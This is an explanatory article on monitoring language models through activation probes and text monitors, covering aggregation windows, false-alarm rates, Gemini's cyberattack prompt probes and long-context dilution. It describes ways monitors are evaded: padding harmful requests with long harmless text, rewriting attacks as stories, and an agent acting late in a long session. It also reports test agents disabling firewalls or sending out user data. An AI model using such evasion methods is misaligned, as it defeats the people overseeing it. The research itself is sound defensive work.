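# When to Monitor a Language Model's Internal State During Long Generations, and Over What Window

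## How a monitor reads a model's internal state

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that never appear in its answer. Activation monitoring means running a small classifier over these numbers while the model works, to catch a user's harmful intent, a factual error or misbehaviour by the model itself. Google DeepMind has already put such classifiers into the live Gemini system to catch requests for help with cyber attacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a reviewing model, an investigating agent and human responders.

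The obvious alternative to a classifier on activations is a second language model that reads the text. Kramár and colleagues point out that this can double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. A classifier reuses activations that the first model computes anyway, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it needs about a million times less compute. This makes it practical to check every token, but doing so may still be a mistake. The operator has to decide when to take a score and over how many tokens to combine the scores, and a bad choice can hide a real signal or set off an alarm on nearly every long text.

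### Prompt, answer, activation

*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes two phases in how a model handles a request. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first token of its answer. During decoding, it writes the rest one token at a time, feeding each new token back in to get the next, until it produces a special token that marks the end. Decoding can't run in parallel because each token depends on the one before.

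In both phases, every token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for it, called the token's activation or hidden state at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, according to *Stream2LLM* (2026), so it computes about 131,000 of these numbers per token. Most monitors use a small part of them. For example, McKenzie and colleagues used activations from layer 31 of the 80 in a larger Llama model.

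A token's activation depends on the earlier text as well as the token itself, because each layer uses a mechanism called attention to add information from all earlier tokens. The word "it" therefore gets a different activation after a paragraph about bread than after one about a bomb.

### From activation to score

A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

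s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x₁ to x_d are the numbers in the activation, w₁ to w_d are the weights and b is the constant. For example, if the activation has only three numbers (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), the weights are (1.0, 0.5, 1.5) and the constant is −1, the score is 0.5 − 0.6 + 3.0 − 1 = 1.9. The logistic function converts this score to a value between 0 and 1, in this case 0.87. The monitor raises an alarm if the value exceeds a threshold.

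The weights and the constant come from training on labelled examples, some harmful and some harmless. The threshold is chosen separately, and even a good probe is of little use if its threshold is badly placed. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a small test on AI agents that had read planted malicious instructions. Given one attempt in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction and one in which it did not, the probe scored the first higher about 92% of the time. Yet at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent had obeyed at least once.

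### When to take the score

One option is to score the whole prompt once, before the model starts to answer. By the end of prefill there is an activation for every prompt token. The monitor scores each one and combines the scores into a single number, such as their mean, their maximum or the last token's score. If that number is too high, the operator can block the request before the user receives any of the answer. The drawback is that the score can't take the answer into account, because it hasn't been generated yet. Models refuse many harmful requests on their own, and an innocent-looking prompt sometimes leads to a harmful answer.

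The monitor can also keep scoring during decoding, giving each token a score and raising an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. This lets the operator stop an answer partway through. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies this stopping rule in a general form, where the unit scored may be a token, a reasoning step or a whole reply in a conversation.

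Single-token scores fluctuate, as *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) notes, and one stray spike is enough to stop a harmless answer. A monitor can therefore average the scores over a sliding window of, say, the most recent 16 tokens, which moves forward by one with each new token. Some systems instead use an exponential moving average (EMA), a running average in which older scores gradually count for less. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give convenience as the reason for using an EMA. It requires storing only one number between tokens, while a window requires storing all the scores inside it.

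### A short window still covers a long text

A monitor with a 16-token window can still use information from before the window, because it reads activations that the model computed from all the text up to that point. Suppose the window covers tokens 50,001 to 50,016 and they read "now add the second one slowly and keep stirring". A classifier that received only those words would have no earlier context, and the words could come from a cookbook. But the model computed their activations from a context that includes the passage 40,000 tokens earlier where the user named the chemicals.

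In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI company Reflection AI, compare two of their probes for monitoring its model Beam. The comparison gives some idea of how much of that history survives in a form a probe can use. One probe scores each token from its current activation alone, while the other also uses a running memory passed from token to token. They divided long agent sessions into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and had a language model label every chunk. With thresholds set by the same procedure, the probe with memory caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and the one without caught 83.3%, though the probe with memory also flagged more of the harmless chunks (10.8% against 8.7%). For whole sessions, the detection rates were much closer, at 94.1% with memory and 92.7% without. The probes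 also differed in a few other settings, which may have affected the results, but the comparison suggests that single activations contain most of the information needed to recognise a harmful session, and that memory helps mainly in finding the harmful part.

The same dependence on earlier text can make a monitor's scores misleading, because a harmful question may keep them high throughout a polite refusal. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (Sing Team, Ant Group, 2026) introduces a benchmark for monitors that run during decoding. One of its six tiers pairs unsafe questions with safe refusals to find probes that react to the question rather than the answer.

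### How a long text dilutes a short signal

The choice of window matters most when the harmful part is short and the text around it is long. In an invented example, a text of 100,000 tokens has an unbroken run of 50 harmful tokens somewhere in it. The harmless tokens' scores average 0 and the harmful tokens' scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. We assume for now that the scores are normally distributed and independent.

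Averaging over the whole text dilutes the harmful run too much to detect it reliably. The run raises the mean by 50 × 3 / 100,000 = 0.0015, but the mean of 100,000 such scores varies by chance from text to text by about 1/√100,000, or 0.003. Because the chance variation is twice as large as the increase, no threshold on the mean can reliably separate texts that contain the run from texts that don't.

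The highest single score does better. It averages about 4.4 among the harmless tokens and about 5.3 among the harmful ones. But the operator would need a threshold of about 5.2 to limit false alarms to one harmless text in a hundred, and the monitor would then miss roughly half of the harmful runs.

A 16-token window averages 16 independent scores, which cuts their spread to 1/√16 = 0.25. The highest average among harmless windows in the text is then near 1.1, while windows inside the harmful run average near 3. A threshold of 1.3 keeps false alarms below one text in a hundred and misses almost no harmful runs.

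Lengthening the window helps up to a point and then brings the dilution back:

| Tokens averaged | Expected mean where the harmful run is | Random spread of the mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.14 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.003 | 0.5 |

The ratio is best when the window is exactly as long as the harmful passage, but the operator does not know that length in advance. The example also assumes that the harmful tokens are consecutive. If they were scattered individually through the text, a window would make the ratio worse.

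Real scores are not independent, so these figures are not forecasts for an actual probe. Neighbouring tokens share almost all of their context, and their scores tend to move together. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports this for a different kind of token score, one used by detectors of machine-written text, and the same should hold for activations. If adjacent scores had a correlation of 0.9, fading with distance, averaging 16 of them would reduce the spread only from 1 to about 0.78. The highest-scoring harmless windows would then score about as high as the harmful ones, and the window would lose most of its advantage.

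### More looks, more false alarms

A monitor that takes 100,000 scores has 100,000 chances to be wrong. If each look at a harmless text has a probability p of a false alarm, and the looks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n looks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0001, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1% over an answer of 120 tokens and above 99.99% over 100,000 tokens. Getting back to 1% on the longer text requires lowering p to about one in ten million, which is why the example used a threshold of 5.2. At this higher threshold, the monitor misses more harmful passages.

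The same arithmetic applies to monitors that check less often. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% false alarm rate, the rate for an agent's whole task is about 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. The increase is smaller when false alarms are correlated. If all the checks on a given text tended to fail together, the rate for the text would stay close to p. In general, Gao notes, it lies somewhere between p and n times p (or 100%, if that is lower), and the rate per token is not enough to determine where.

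So it makes sense to measure false alarms on whole texts. Schirmer and colleagues define the risk of a false alarm as the chance that any score in a safe sequence crosses the threshold, and they choose the threshold to keep that chance below a set level. Alfano and colleagues set theirs so that at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions get a flag, because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session. Measuring whole texts takes more data than it may seem to, because a session of 100,000 tokens counts as only one example. Gao calculates that an operator who wants 95% confidence that no more than 5% of harmless tasks will trigger an alarm needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks before any threshold qualifies. Those tasks don't show how many harmful tasks the monitor will catch.

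A threshold set in this way can still give a different false-alarm rate when the texts change. Alfano and colleagues' 5% setting flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in their main test but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some of which ran to a million tokens. Gao's thresholds were meant to give a 10% rate but gave between 18.7% and 20% on new cases. The coding result is more encouraging because it shows that a per-token monitor can run over very long sessions without raising many false alarms, at least when most of the work in them is far from anything the monitor should flag.

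### Detection delay and overhead

A monitor can be slow in two ways. Detection delay is the number of tokens or steps between the onset of the unwanted behaviour and the alarm. Overhead is the extra computation or waiting time that monitoring adds to generation. In the invented example, with a 16-token window and a threshold of 1.3, the average crosses the threshold only after about seven harmful tokens, because the harmless scores still in the window hold it down. Faster hardware would not shorten this delay, and a monitor with no detection delay could still make every user wait.

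Alfano and colleagues measured the two separately. Their monitoring was inline, meaning the system released each token only once its score had arrived. An asynchronous monitor runs beside the model and reports later, so the user may already have the text before it raises an alarm. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on the same processors as the model, inline monitoring reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

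Despite its low overhead, the monitor sometimes raised its first alert late or not at all. Of 2,828 harmful sessions in the test, the first alert came during the first harmful chunk in 1,586 and before it in 279. It came after that chunk in 795 sessions (28%) and never came in 168. The chunks are too coarse to measure the delay in tokens. Some of the 279 early alerts may have been correct, because the researchers reviewed flagged chunks labeled "harmless" and found that many seemed to contain something harmful.

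## Gemini: screening a whole prompt before the answer

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini screen prompts for requests for help with cyberattacks. They score only the prompt, so an alarm can stop a harmful answer before it begins. Detection is difficult because a prompt can run to about a million tokens and the harmful request may be a single sentence. The January 2026 study that informed their design compared thirteen probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe caught nearly all of the long attacks or almost none, depending on the aggregation rule.

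### One request among several code repositories

The main training data contained no long prompts. It consisted of 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks, which were all under 10,000 tokens.

The researchers made long test prompts by padding short ones with code. For the harmless prompts, they took coding questions from real users, with personal details removed, and had Gemini recall several code repositories on related subjects. They added this code before or after each question until the prompt was close to the model's limit, for an average of more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

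The researchers excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they reused requests from the training data. The final test probably had 231 long attacks, since all but one of the published miss rates match a whole number of prompts out of 231. Each attack would then change the miss rate by about 0.4 percentage points. There were 812 long harmless prompts.

Each probe used one threshold for both short and long prompts. The researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on separate validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to the share of ordinary prompts flagged, 5 to the share of attacks missed, and 2 to the share of harmless cybersecurity questions flagged. False alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks because almost all real prompts are harmless. The validation data included long prompts, which influenced the threshold and the choice of the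 best of 100 training runs, even for probes trained only on short text.

### The aggregation rules

Most rules start from one score s per token. Attention rules instead use a value v for each token, which replaces the score, and a number a, which determines how much that value counts. In the table, n is the number of tokens in the prompt, t is a token's position and w is the length of a sliding window.

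| Rule | Formula | Effect on a short harmful passage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | Shrinks in proportion to the length of the prompt |
| Last token | sₙ | Lost unless the final activation still reflects it |
| Maximum | highest sₜ | Kept in full, like any harmless spike |
| Maximum of an EMA | highest mₜ, where mₜ = γsₜ + (1 − γ)mₜ₋₁ | Kept if it lasts long enough for the average to rise |
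| Softmax | Σ e^(sₜ/φ) sₜ / Σ e^(sₜ/φ) | Counts for more than in the mean, but still shrinks |
| Attention | Σ e^(aₜ) vₜ / Σ e^(aₜ) | Kept only if its a is far above that of the other tokens |
| MultiMax | highest vₜ for each head, added over the heads | Kept in full, even if it is one token long |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest (sₜ₋w₊₁ + … + sₜ) / w | Kept if it fills most of a window |
| Maximum of rolling attention | the attention formula within each window of w tokens, then the highest result | Kept, because it competes only with tokens in the same window |

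McKenzie and colleagues introduced the rolling-means rule in June 2025, with a window of 40 tokens. As far as they knew, nobody had used it or the softmax rule for activation probes before. The EMA rule comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. The DeepMind researchers combined the rolling window with attention, shortened it to ten tokens, and chose this probe for their further experiments.

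In the earlier invented example, where 50 harmful tokens with an average score of 3 sit among 100,000, the mean hardly moves. An EMA with γ = 0.1 rises to about 2 after ten harmful tokens and to 2.98 after all 50. The rule keeps the highest value the EMA reaches, so harmless code after the request can't lower the result.

An attention probe learns which tokens matter, so it could in principle give almost no weight to the harmless ones. But the weights add up to one, and every harmless token takes a small share. For the 50 harmful tokens to receive half of the total weight, each must count about 2,000 times as much as an average harmless token, so its a must be about 7.6 higher. In a text of 500 tokens with the same 50 harmful ones, each would need to count only nine times as much, with an a about 2.2 higher. A probe can therefore do very well on short training prompts without learning a difference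 in a that is large enough for long ones.

MultiMax drops the averaging. The probe has several heads, each of which computes v in its own way, and its score is the sum of each head's highest value in the prompt. A single harmful token can be enough to trigger the probe, but so can a single unusual harmless one. The highest values may also come from unrelated parts of the prompt, so harmless fragments have more chances to add up to a high score when the prompt is long.

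Rolling attention spreads the weight over a window of ten tokens, so a harmful token shares it with at most nine others, however long the prompt is. Because the probe can still put nearly all of the weight on one token in the window, this rule protects less against isolated spikes than a plain average of ten scores.

### Averages did better on short texts

McKenzie and colleagues had earlier compared six of these rules and ranked them in nearly the opposite order. They trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The training texts were synthetic and roughly 20 to 200 words long, and no text in the six outside test datasets exceeded 4,000 tokens. Attention, softmax and the mean did best. The last-token rule did poorly on every dataset, and the maximum and the rolling means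 came close to the best three on only one, a set of medical dialogues.

Their explanation is that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, and only the three best rules take all of them into account. The result is hard to apply to the Gemini probes, because the study used much shorter texts and tested for a different property. A request for malware makes a whole prompt harmful even if the rest is innocent code, whereas a single alarming word rarely makes a conversation high-stakes.

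Even so, McKenzie and colleagues saw signs of dilution in a one-sentence text. Their attention probe could score a request for instructions on harassing people lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary. The probe was also sensitive to single words. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed the word "emergency".

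The DeepMind researchers also found that averaging works well when texts resemble the training data. On a set of public classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic, their plain attention probe did slightly better than the rolling one, whose window helped only on long prompts.

### Misses and false alarms on long prompts

The table gives results on the long prompts for two sets of thresholds. The stricter set comes from an earlier stage of the study, when missed attacks had a weight of 1, so the probes raised fewer alarms. The researchers later raised the weight to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. The probe trained on long prompts appears only in the main results.

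| Probe | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Missed, stricter threshold | Flagged, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0% | 92.2% | 0% |
| Linear, maximum of an EMA | 1.7% | 13.6% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | – | – |

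If the test contained 231 attacks, the mean probe missed 229 of them and the attention probe missed 203. The study's table shows that the attention probe flagged none of the 812 harmless prompts, although the text attributes its poor performance to flagging too much on long prompts. Results at the stricter thresholds show the same pattern. The missed attacks fit the arithmetic above, in which harmless tokens take weight away from the request and lower the score. A separate, lower threshold for long prompts might catch some of these attacks, but it would also cause false alarms that don't appear with a single threshold for all lengths.

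Attention can also cause false positives. Alfano and colleagues trained a similar attention probe on long agent sessions, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. It caught 88.4% of harmful chunks but also flagged 16.7% of harmless ones, nearly twice the share flagged by their probe without memory. This is probably because the attention average covers everything up to the current token, so an earlier harmful passage keeps the score high during later harmless work. That isn't a problem when screening a prompt once, because the operator only wants to know whether the prompt contains a harmful request.

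The EMA probe solved the dilution problem but created many false alarms. It missed only four attacks but flagged 110 harmless prompts, while the selected rolling probe missed seven and flagged ten. Even with the stricter threshold, the EMA probe missed more attacks and flagged more harmless prompts than the rolling probe did with its ordinary one, so a low threshold doesn't fully explain its errors. MultiMax also did worse than the rolling probe in this comparison. Over all the test data, the weighted error was 2.6% for the rolling probe, 6.2% for the mean probe and 8.6% for the EMA probe. The EMA probe did worst of these three because false alarms on ordinary prompts were weighted so heavily.

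The EMA may have done worse partly because its probe was linear. The mean probe was also linear, while the others first passed each activation through a small neural network. The researchers had tuned their training procedure for these larger probes, and on the public tasks their linear probe did much worse than a standard linear method from earlier work. Comparing attention over the whole prompt with attention within a window is fairer, because both probes use the larger design. Restricting attention to ten-token windows and taking the highest result reduced the miss rate from 87.9% to 3.0%.

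An automated search also produced probes that take the highest value over all the tokens. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, and started it from a plain attention probe. The search tried about 2,500 designs, and the final one used the lowest value as well as the highest. It missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. This design was trained only on short prompts, but the search had used results on long ones to decide which designs to keep.

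A few technical terms can dominate the score under a maximum-type rule, a weakness that code repositories may not expose. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* tested rolling attention on open models, using test sets that included harmless expert texts full of the same chemical terms as dangerous requests. On a measure that emphasises low false alarm rates, rolling attention scored 70.1% with Llama-3.1-8B. A probe based on 16-token means, with smoothing already applied during training, scored 78.9%. Averaging the eight highest windows raised this to 81.0%, but the variation between training runs was large enough to account for this gain.

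The windows overlap, so eight neighbouring ones cover only 23 tokens, and one harmful sentence can fill them all. Averaging eight windows should therefore let the rule catch short harmful requests while giving less weight to isolated words. These tests don't show whether it would work on prompts of a million tokens. The exchanges about chemical and biological weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens.

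### Training on long prompts

Another solution is to keep the attention rule but train it on long prompts, so that it learns to give harmless code less weight. In the DeepMind study, this cut the attention probe's misses from 87.9% to 1.3%, with false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Its weighted error was 2.4%, slightly lower than the selected rolling probe's 2.6%.

Training on long prompts raised the training cost 22-fold. Long prompts produce so many activations that the full training set no longer fits in the processors' memory, even on a large cluster. A million-token prompt in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B would produce about 8 gigabytes of activations at a single layer, at two bytes per number. The researchers had to build a system to move the data in and out of memory during training.

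Only training requires these extra resources. Once trained, either kind of probe can process a prompt token by token without storing all the earlier activations, so the compute it needs grows in proportion to the prompt's length. An operator who trains a probe once and runs it for months might well accept the more demanding training. The case for the rolling rule is stronger when the operator retrains often or tries many designs. The rolling rule also avoids the need to collect examples of every length that users might send.

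### Sending doubtful prompts to a language model

The study also instructed language models to decide whether a prompt sought help with a cyberattack. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.0% and missed 6.1% of the long attacks, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.4%. *LongGuard* (2026) found that dilution can also arise in a classifier's own attention, so it can occur even when the classifier reads the text directly. A language model that checks every prompt also has to process up to a million tokens a second time.

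A cascade uses the language model only for doubtful cases. The DeepMind version accepts prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold and sends the rest to Flash. The best setting had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone. It sent about 8% of cases to Flash, though an appendix puts the share at about 3%. Sending more cases raised the error again, because Flash's wrong answers then replaced some of the probe's correct ones. The confidence intervals of most settings overlap, so the exact share matters less than the finding that a small one is enough.

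The cascade can correct a diluted score only if the score falls between the two thresholds. If averaging pushes an attack's score below the lower threshold, the prompt passes without reaching Flash. So before adding a language model, the operator still needs an aggregation rule that preserves short signals.

McKenzie and colleagues had earlier built a similar cascade, which they believed was the first to combine activation probes with language models for monitoring. They ranked texts by the probe's score, sent those nearest the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the cascade performed as well as the language model alone while sending it only 40% of the texts. They don't recommend this selection method for a real system. Half of their test texts were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between the classes, but in ordinary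 traffic the median prompt would usually be plainly harmless.

### Conversations and disguised requests

The researchers also generated conversations that begin with harmless or ambiguous security questions and become malicious over several turns. The selected rolling probe missed 26.3% of these and flagged 11.5% of similar conversations that never became malicious.

The EMA probe missed only 5.4% of the malicious conversations but flagged 75.4% of the harmless ones, so it was nearly useless as a detector here. The mean probe missed 63.3% of the malicious conversations. Flash missed fewer attacks than the rolling probe (13.5%) but flagged more of the harmless conversations (19.7%). A single suspicious passage is weaker evidence of an attack when harmless conversations about security contain similar passages and the intent is clear only from the sequence. The 41 multi-turn attacks in the training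 data may also have been too few for the probes to learn the difference.

Disguised requests were even harder to detect. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as a story, and they checked that the model's answer was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these prompts, while Flash missed 20.7%. The probe missed only 2.4% of prompts in a collection of known jailbreaks, which are ready-made ways of wording or altering a prompt to get past a model's safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each story without feedback from earlier attempts. In preliminary tests, independent repeats of the first attempt had worked better than letting the attacker learn from its failures. A real attacker can make many attempts, so the miss rate for a single attempt understates the risk.

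The ranking of the best probes is also uncertain. When the researchers resampled their training runs, the selected probe beat the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of comparisons and the two linear probes in all of them, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design in only 51%. The results are strong evidence that a rule for long prompts should preserve local peaks, but they don't show which of the leading rules does this best.

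These results all concern prompts. The researchers did not test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through an answer, so we can't tell from their study how many harmful answers follow from prompts that look innocent. Alfano and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a monitor can detect early. They replayed successful attacks that an outside red team (a group hired to attack the system) had recorded against the model Beam, and counted those their monitor had not flagged by the end of the answer. Monitoring reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, and most detections came before the answer began. However, the attacks had not been adapted to the monitor, and for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours targeted, the monitor still missed at least one successful attack.

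## Why a short harmful passage gets lost in a long text

The Gemini probes missed short attacks when their aggregation rule averaged over the whole prompt. A language model that reads a text and gives one verdict has no such rule, but it can also miss a short harmful passage. Its attention takes a weighted average of information from many tokens, and the verdict depends on how much information about the passage remains. A better aggregation rule can't fix this loss, because it happens before there are any scores to combine. Most experiments on this problem test monitors that read text, and only some of their results apply to probes.

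### How attention spreads out

Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which average information from the tokens so far using the same kind of weights as the Gemini attention probe, so harmless tokens take a share of the weight here too. Suppose a head scores 50 harmful tokens 3 points above all the others. With the same scores, those 50 tokens receive 77% of the weight in a text of 350 tokens but only about 2% in a text of 45,000.

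*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that this spreading is unavoidable if the scores stay within fixed limits. As the text grows, the weights approach an even distribution. To prevent this, the paper proposes a different way of turning scores into weights, which can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero but requires changing the model itself.

A trained model might compensate by scoring the relevant passage higher in longer texts, so we can't tell from this argument alone how much gets lost in practice. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in a small model trained to find one relevant document among many. At a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 91% to 1% as the collection grew to 10,000 documents,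 or about a million tokens. Individual attention heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, so the information was still there but was too weak in the combined output.

The researchers then multiplied the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, which widens the gaps between scores as the collection grows. They also limited how many documents some layers could attend to. Together, these changes raised the share of correct answers on one test set from 0.2% to 20%, about the level of a conventional search method. The model had trained on collections of only 256 documents, so part of the original collapse may have occurred because the test collections were longer than those it had trained on.

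### Padding a passage and repeating it

*LongGuard* tested for the same effect in 13 guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It tested two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. The paper took safe and unsafe samples from 17 existing benchmarks and surrounded each one with Wikipedia text until the total reached a set length between 256 and 32,768 words. On average, the share of unsafe samples caught fell from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest, while the share of safe samples passed hardly changed.

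To test whether length itself caused the drop in detection, the researchers filled the text with copies of the unsafe sample instead of Wikipedia articles. Detection then fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%, so the harmless surrounding text seems to account for most of the drop. The test doesn't fully isolate length, because each copy gives the model another chance to detect the harm, which may offset some of the effect of length.

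For six of the models, the researchers also measured attention from the token at which the model gives its verdict. Between the shortest and the longest padded texts, the share of attention on the unsafe sample fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while the share on the filler grew. The padded texts grew 128-fold, so the sample still received far more attention than its size alone would explain. Even so, the score for "unsafe" fell relative to the score for "safe", in many cases by enough to reverse the verdict. When copies of the sample filled the text instead, the sample's share of attention rose.

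Two further experiments tested whether the lost attention causes the misses. In texts of 8,000 words or more, hiding everything except the unsafe sample and the model's own instructions raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Multiplying the attention on the sample by eight in the 5% of heads that attended to it most consistently added only 6.4 percentage points. Weak attention in those heads therefore explains only some of the misses.

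WildGuard-7B went from catching 86.4% of unsafe samples to catching 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B went from 83.7% to 68.9%, so an operator can't infer a model's performance on long texts from its results on short ones. Most models did worst when the sample was in the middle of the text. For prompts, the average gap between the two ends and the middle grew from about 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384.

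### Leading models on very long transcripts

This problem also affects models stronger than guard models, which are fairly small and trained mostly on short texts. Martin and Roger (2026), in *Classifier Context Rot*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors of coding agents, whose transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens. Each model read a transcript and judged whether the agent had done anything harmful. In one test, the agent maliciously disabled a firewall, and the researchers placed ordinary coding sessions before that transcript. After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, the models missed the subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

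Some of the absolute losses were also large, which matters because a ratio like this can look dramatic when a model misses very little in short texts. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5% for a model that answered without extended reasoning. It fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. The researchers adjusted each model's prompt to keep false alarms on clean transcripts below 2% but did not measure the rate precisely, so comparing lengths for one model is more reliable than comparing models.

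A second test added an obvious attack to one of the agent's commands, such as sending the user's data to an outside address. The models again missed more attacks in long transcripts, especially when the attack was in the middle. They could recognise the same attacks when the transcript ended right after them, so the misses weren't due to an inability to judge the action.

Martin and Roger then inserted a reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. The reminders helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones that had 300,000 harmless tokens on either side. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on transcripts with inserted one-line attacks greatly improved detection of very similar attacks but brought no statistically significant gain on the subtle ones.

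Checking more often also helped. If the monitor judges the transcript up to each new action, that action is always at the end, and all the earlier context is still available. But unless the monitor can reuse its earlier computation, checking after each of 100 equally long actions means processing about 50 times as much text as checking once at the end, so the researchers also tried checking after only some of the actions. With a single check at the end, an agent that intends harm can improve its chances by waiting until late in a long session.

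### When harmless runs look worse

Long texts can also make harmless behaviour look suspicious. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, used simulated runs in which an agent reads a user's emails and pays her friends what she owes them. The malicious versions contained one of four violations:

- a payment to an address that differs from the right one by a single letter
- a payment to the wrong person
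- a large forbidden transfer split into several small ones
- a payment from a budget that the user had ruled out

The researchers lengthened the runs to more than 50,000 tokens by adding email and file searches. Seven Claude models then rated each run's suspiciousness from 1 to 5. The "suspicion gap" is the mean rating of the malicious runs minus the mean rating of matching harmless ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to nearly zero above 50,000 tokens. In some tests above 30,000 tokens, harmless runs received higher ratings than malicious ones.

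Dilution can explain why the two kinds of run became hard to tell apart, but not why the harmless ones would score higher. The researchers suggest that a model that has lost track of events defaults to high suspicion scores. The smaller reversals could also be due to chance, because there were only 60 malicious runs for each violation and length.

Their remedy has two stages. One model reads the whole run and writes a ledger of relevant facts, such as who received money and whom the user had authorised, without judging them. A second model reads only the ledger and gives the rating. Above 50,000 tokens, this raised Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap to more than 1.5 points for most violations. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder tasks. The second model also sometimes missed a transfer split into small payments when the ledger listed the payments neutrally.

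The ledger's advantage may not come mainly from the shorter text, because the first model still has to read everything. That model also receives separate instructions for each violation, while the ordinary monitor has to look for anything suspicious. The ordinary monitor is also told that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious, so it is more likely to overlook a payment to the wrong person.

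Instructions can make a large difference even when the text is short. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), Xu asked nine models whether an assistant's short reply had leaked another customer's data. When the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as an address, telling the models to check for this raised their balanced accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean replies passed. A ledger will probably help less if the operator can't list the likely violations in advance.

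### What carries over to activation monitors

The text monitors in these tests produced a result only after processing the whole text, whereas a per-token probe scores every token. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so later text can't change a harmful passage's activations. A per-token probe should therefore avoid the losses caused by later text, but not necessarily those caused by earlier text. The Gemini results are encouraging on this point, since the rolling probe caught nearly all the attacks in very long prompts.

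A probe that reads only the last token is closer to a guard model, because all the information it uses about the passage must be contained in one activation. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines a monitor of this kind. Instead of training a probe, kNNGuard stores the last-token activations of 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples. It finds the 13 that most resemble the new text's activation and scores the text by how many of those are harmful, giving closer matches more weight. It does this at nine layers and combines the results. The system also compares the texts themselves, but the following figures are for the activations alone.

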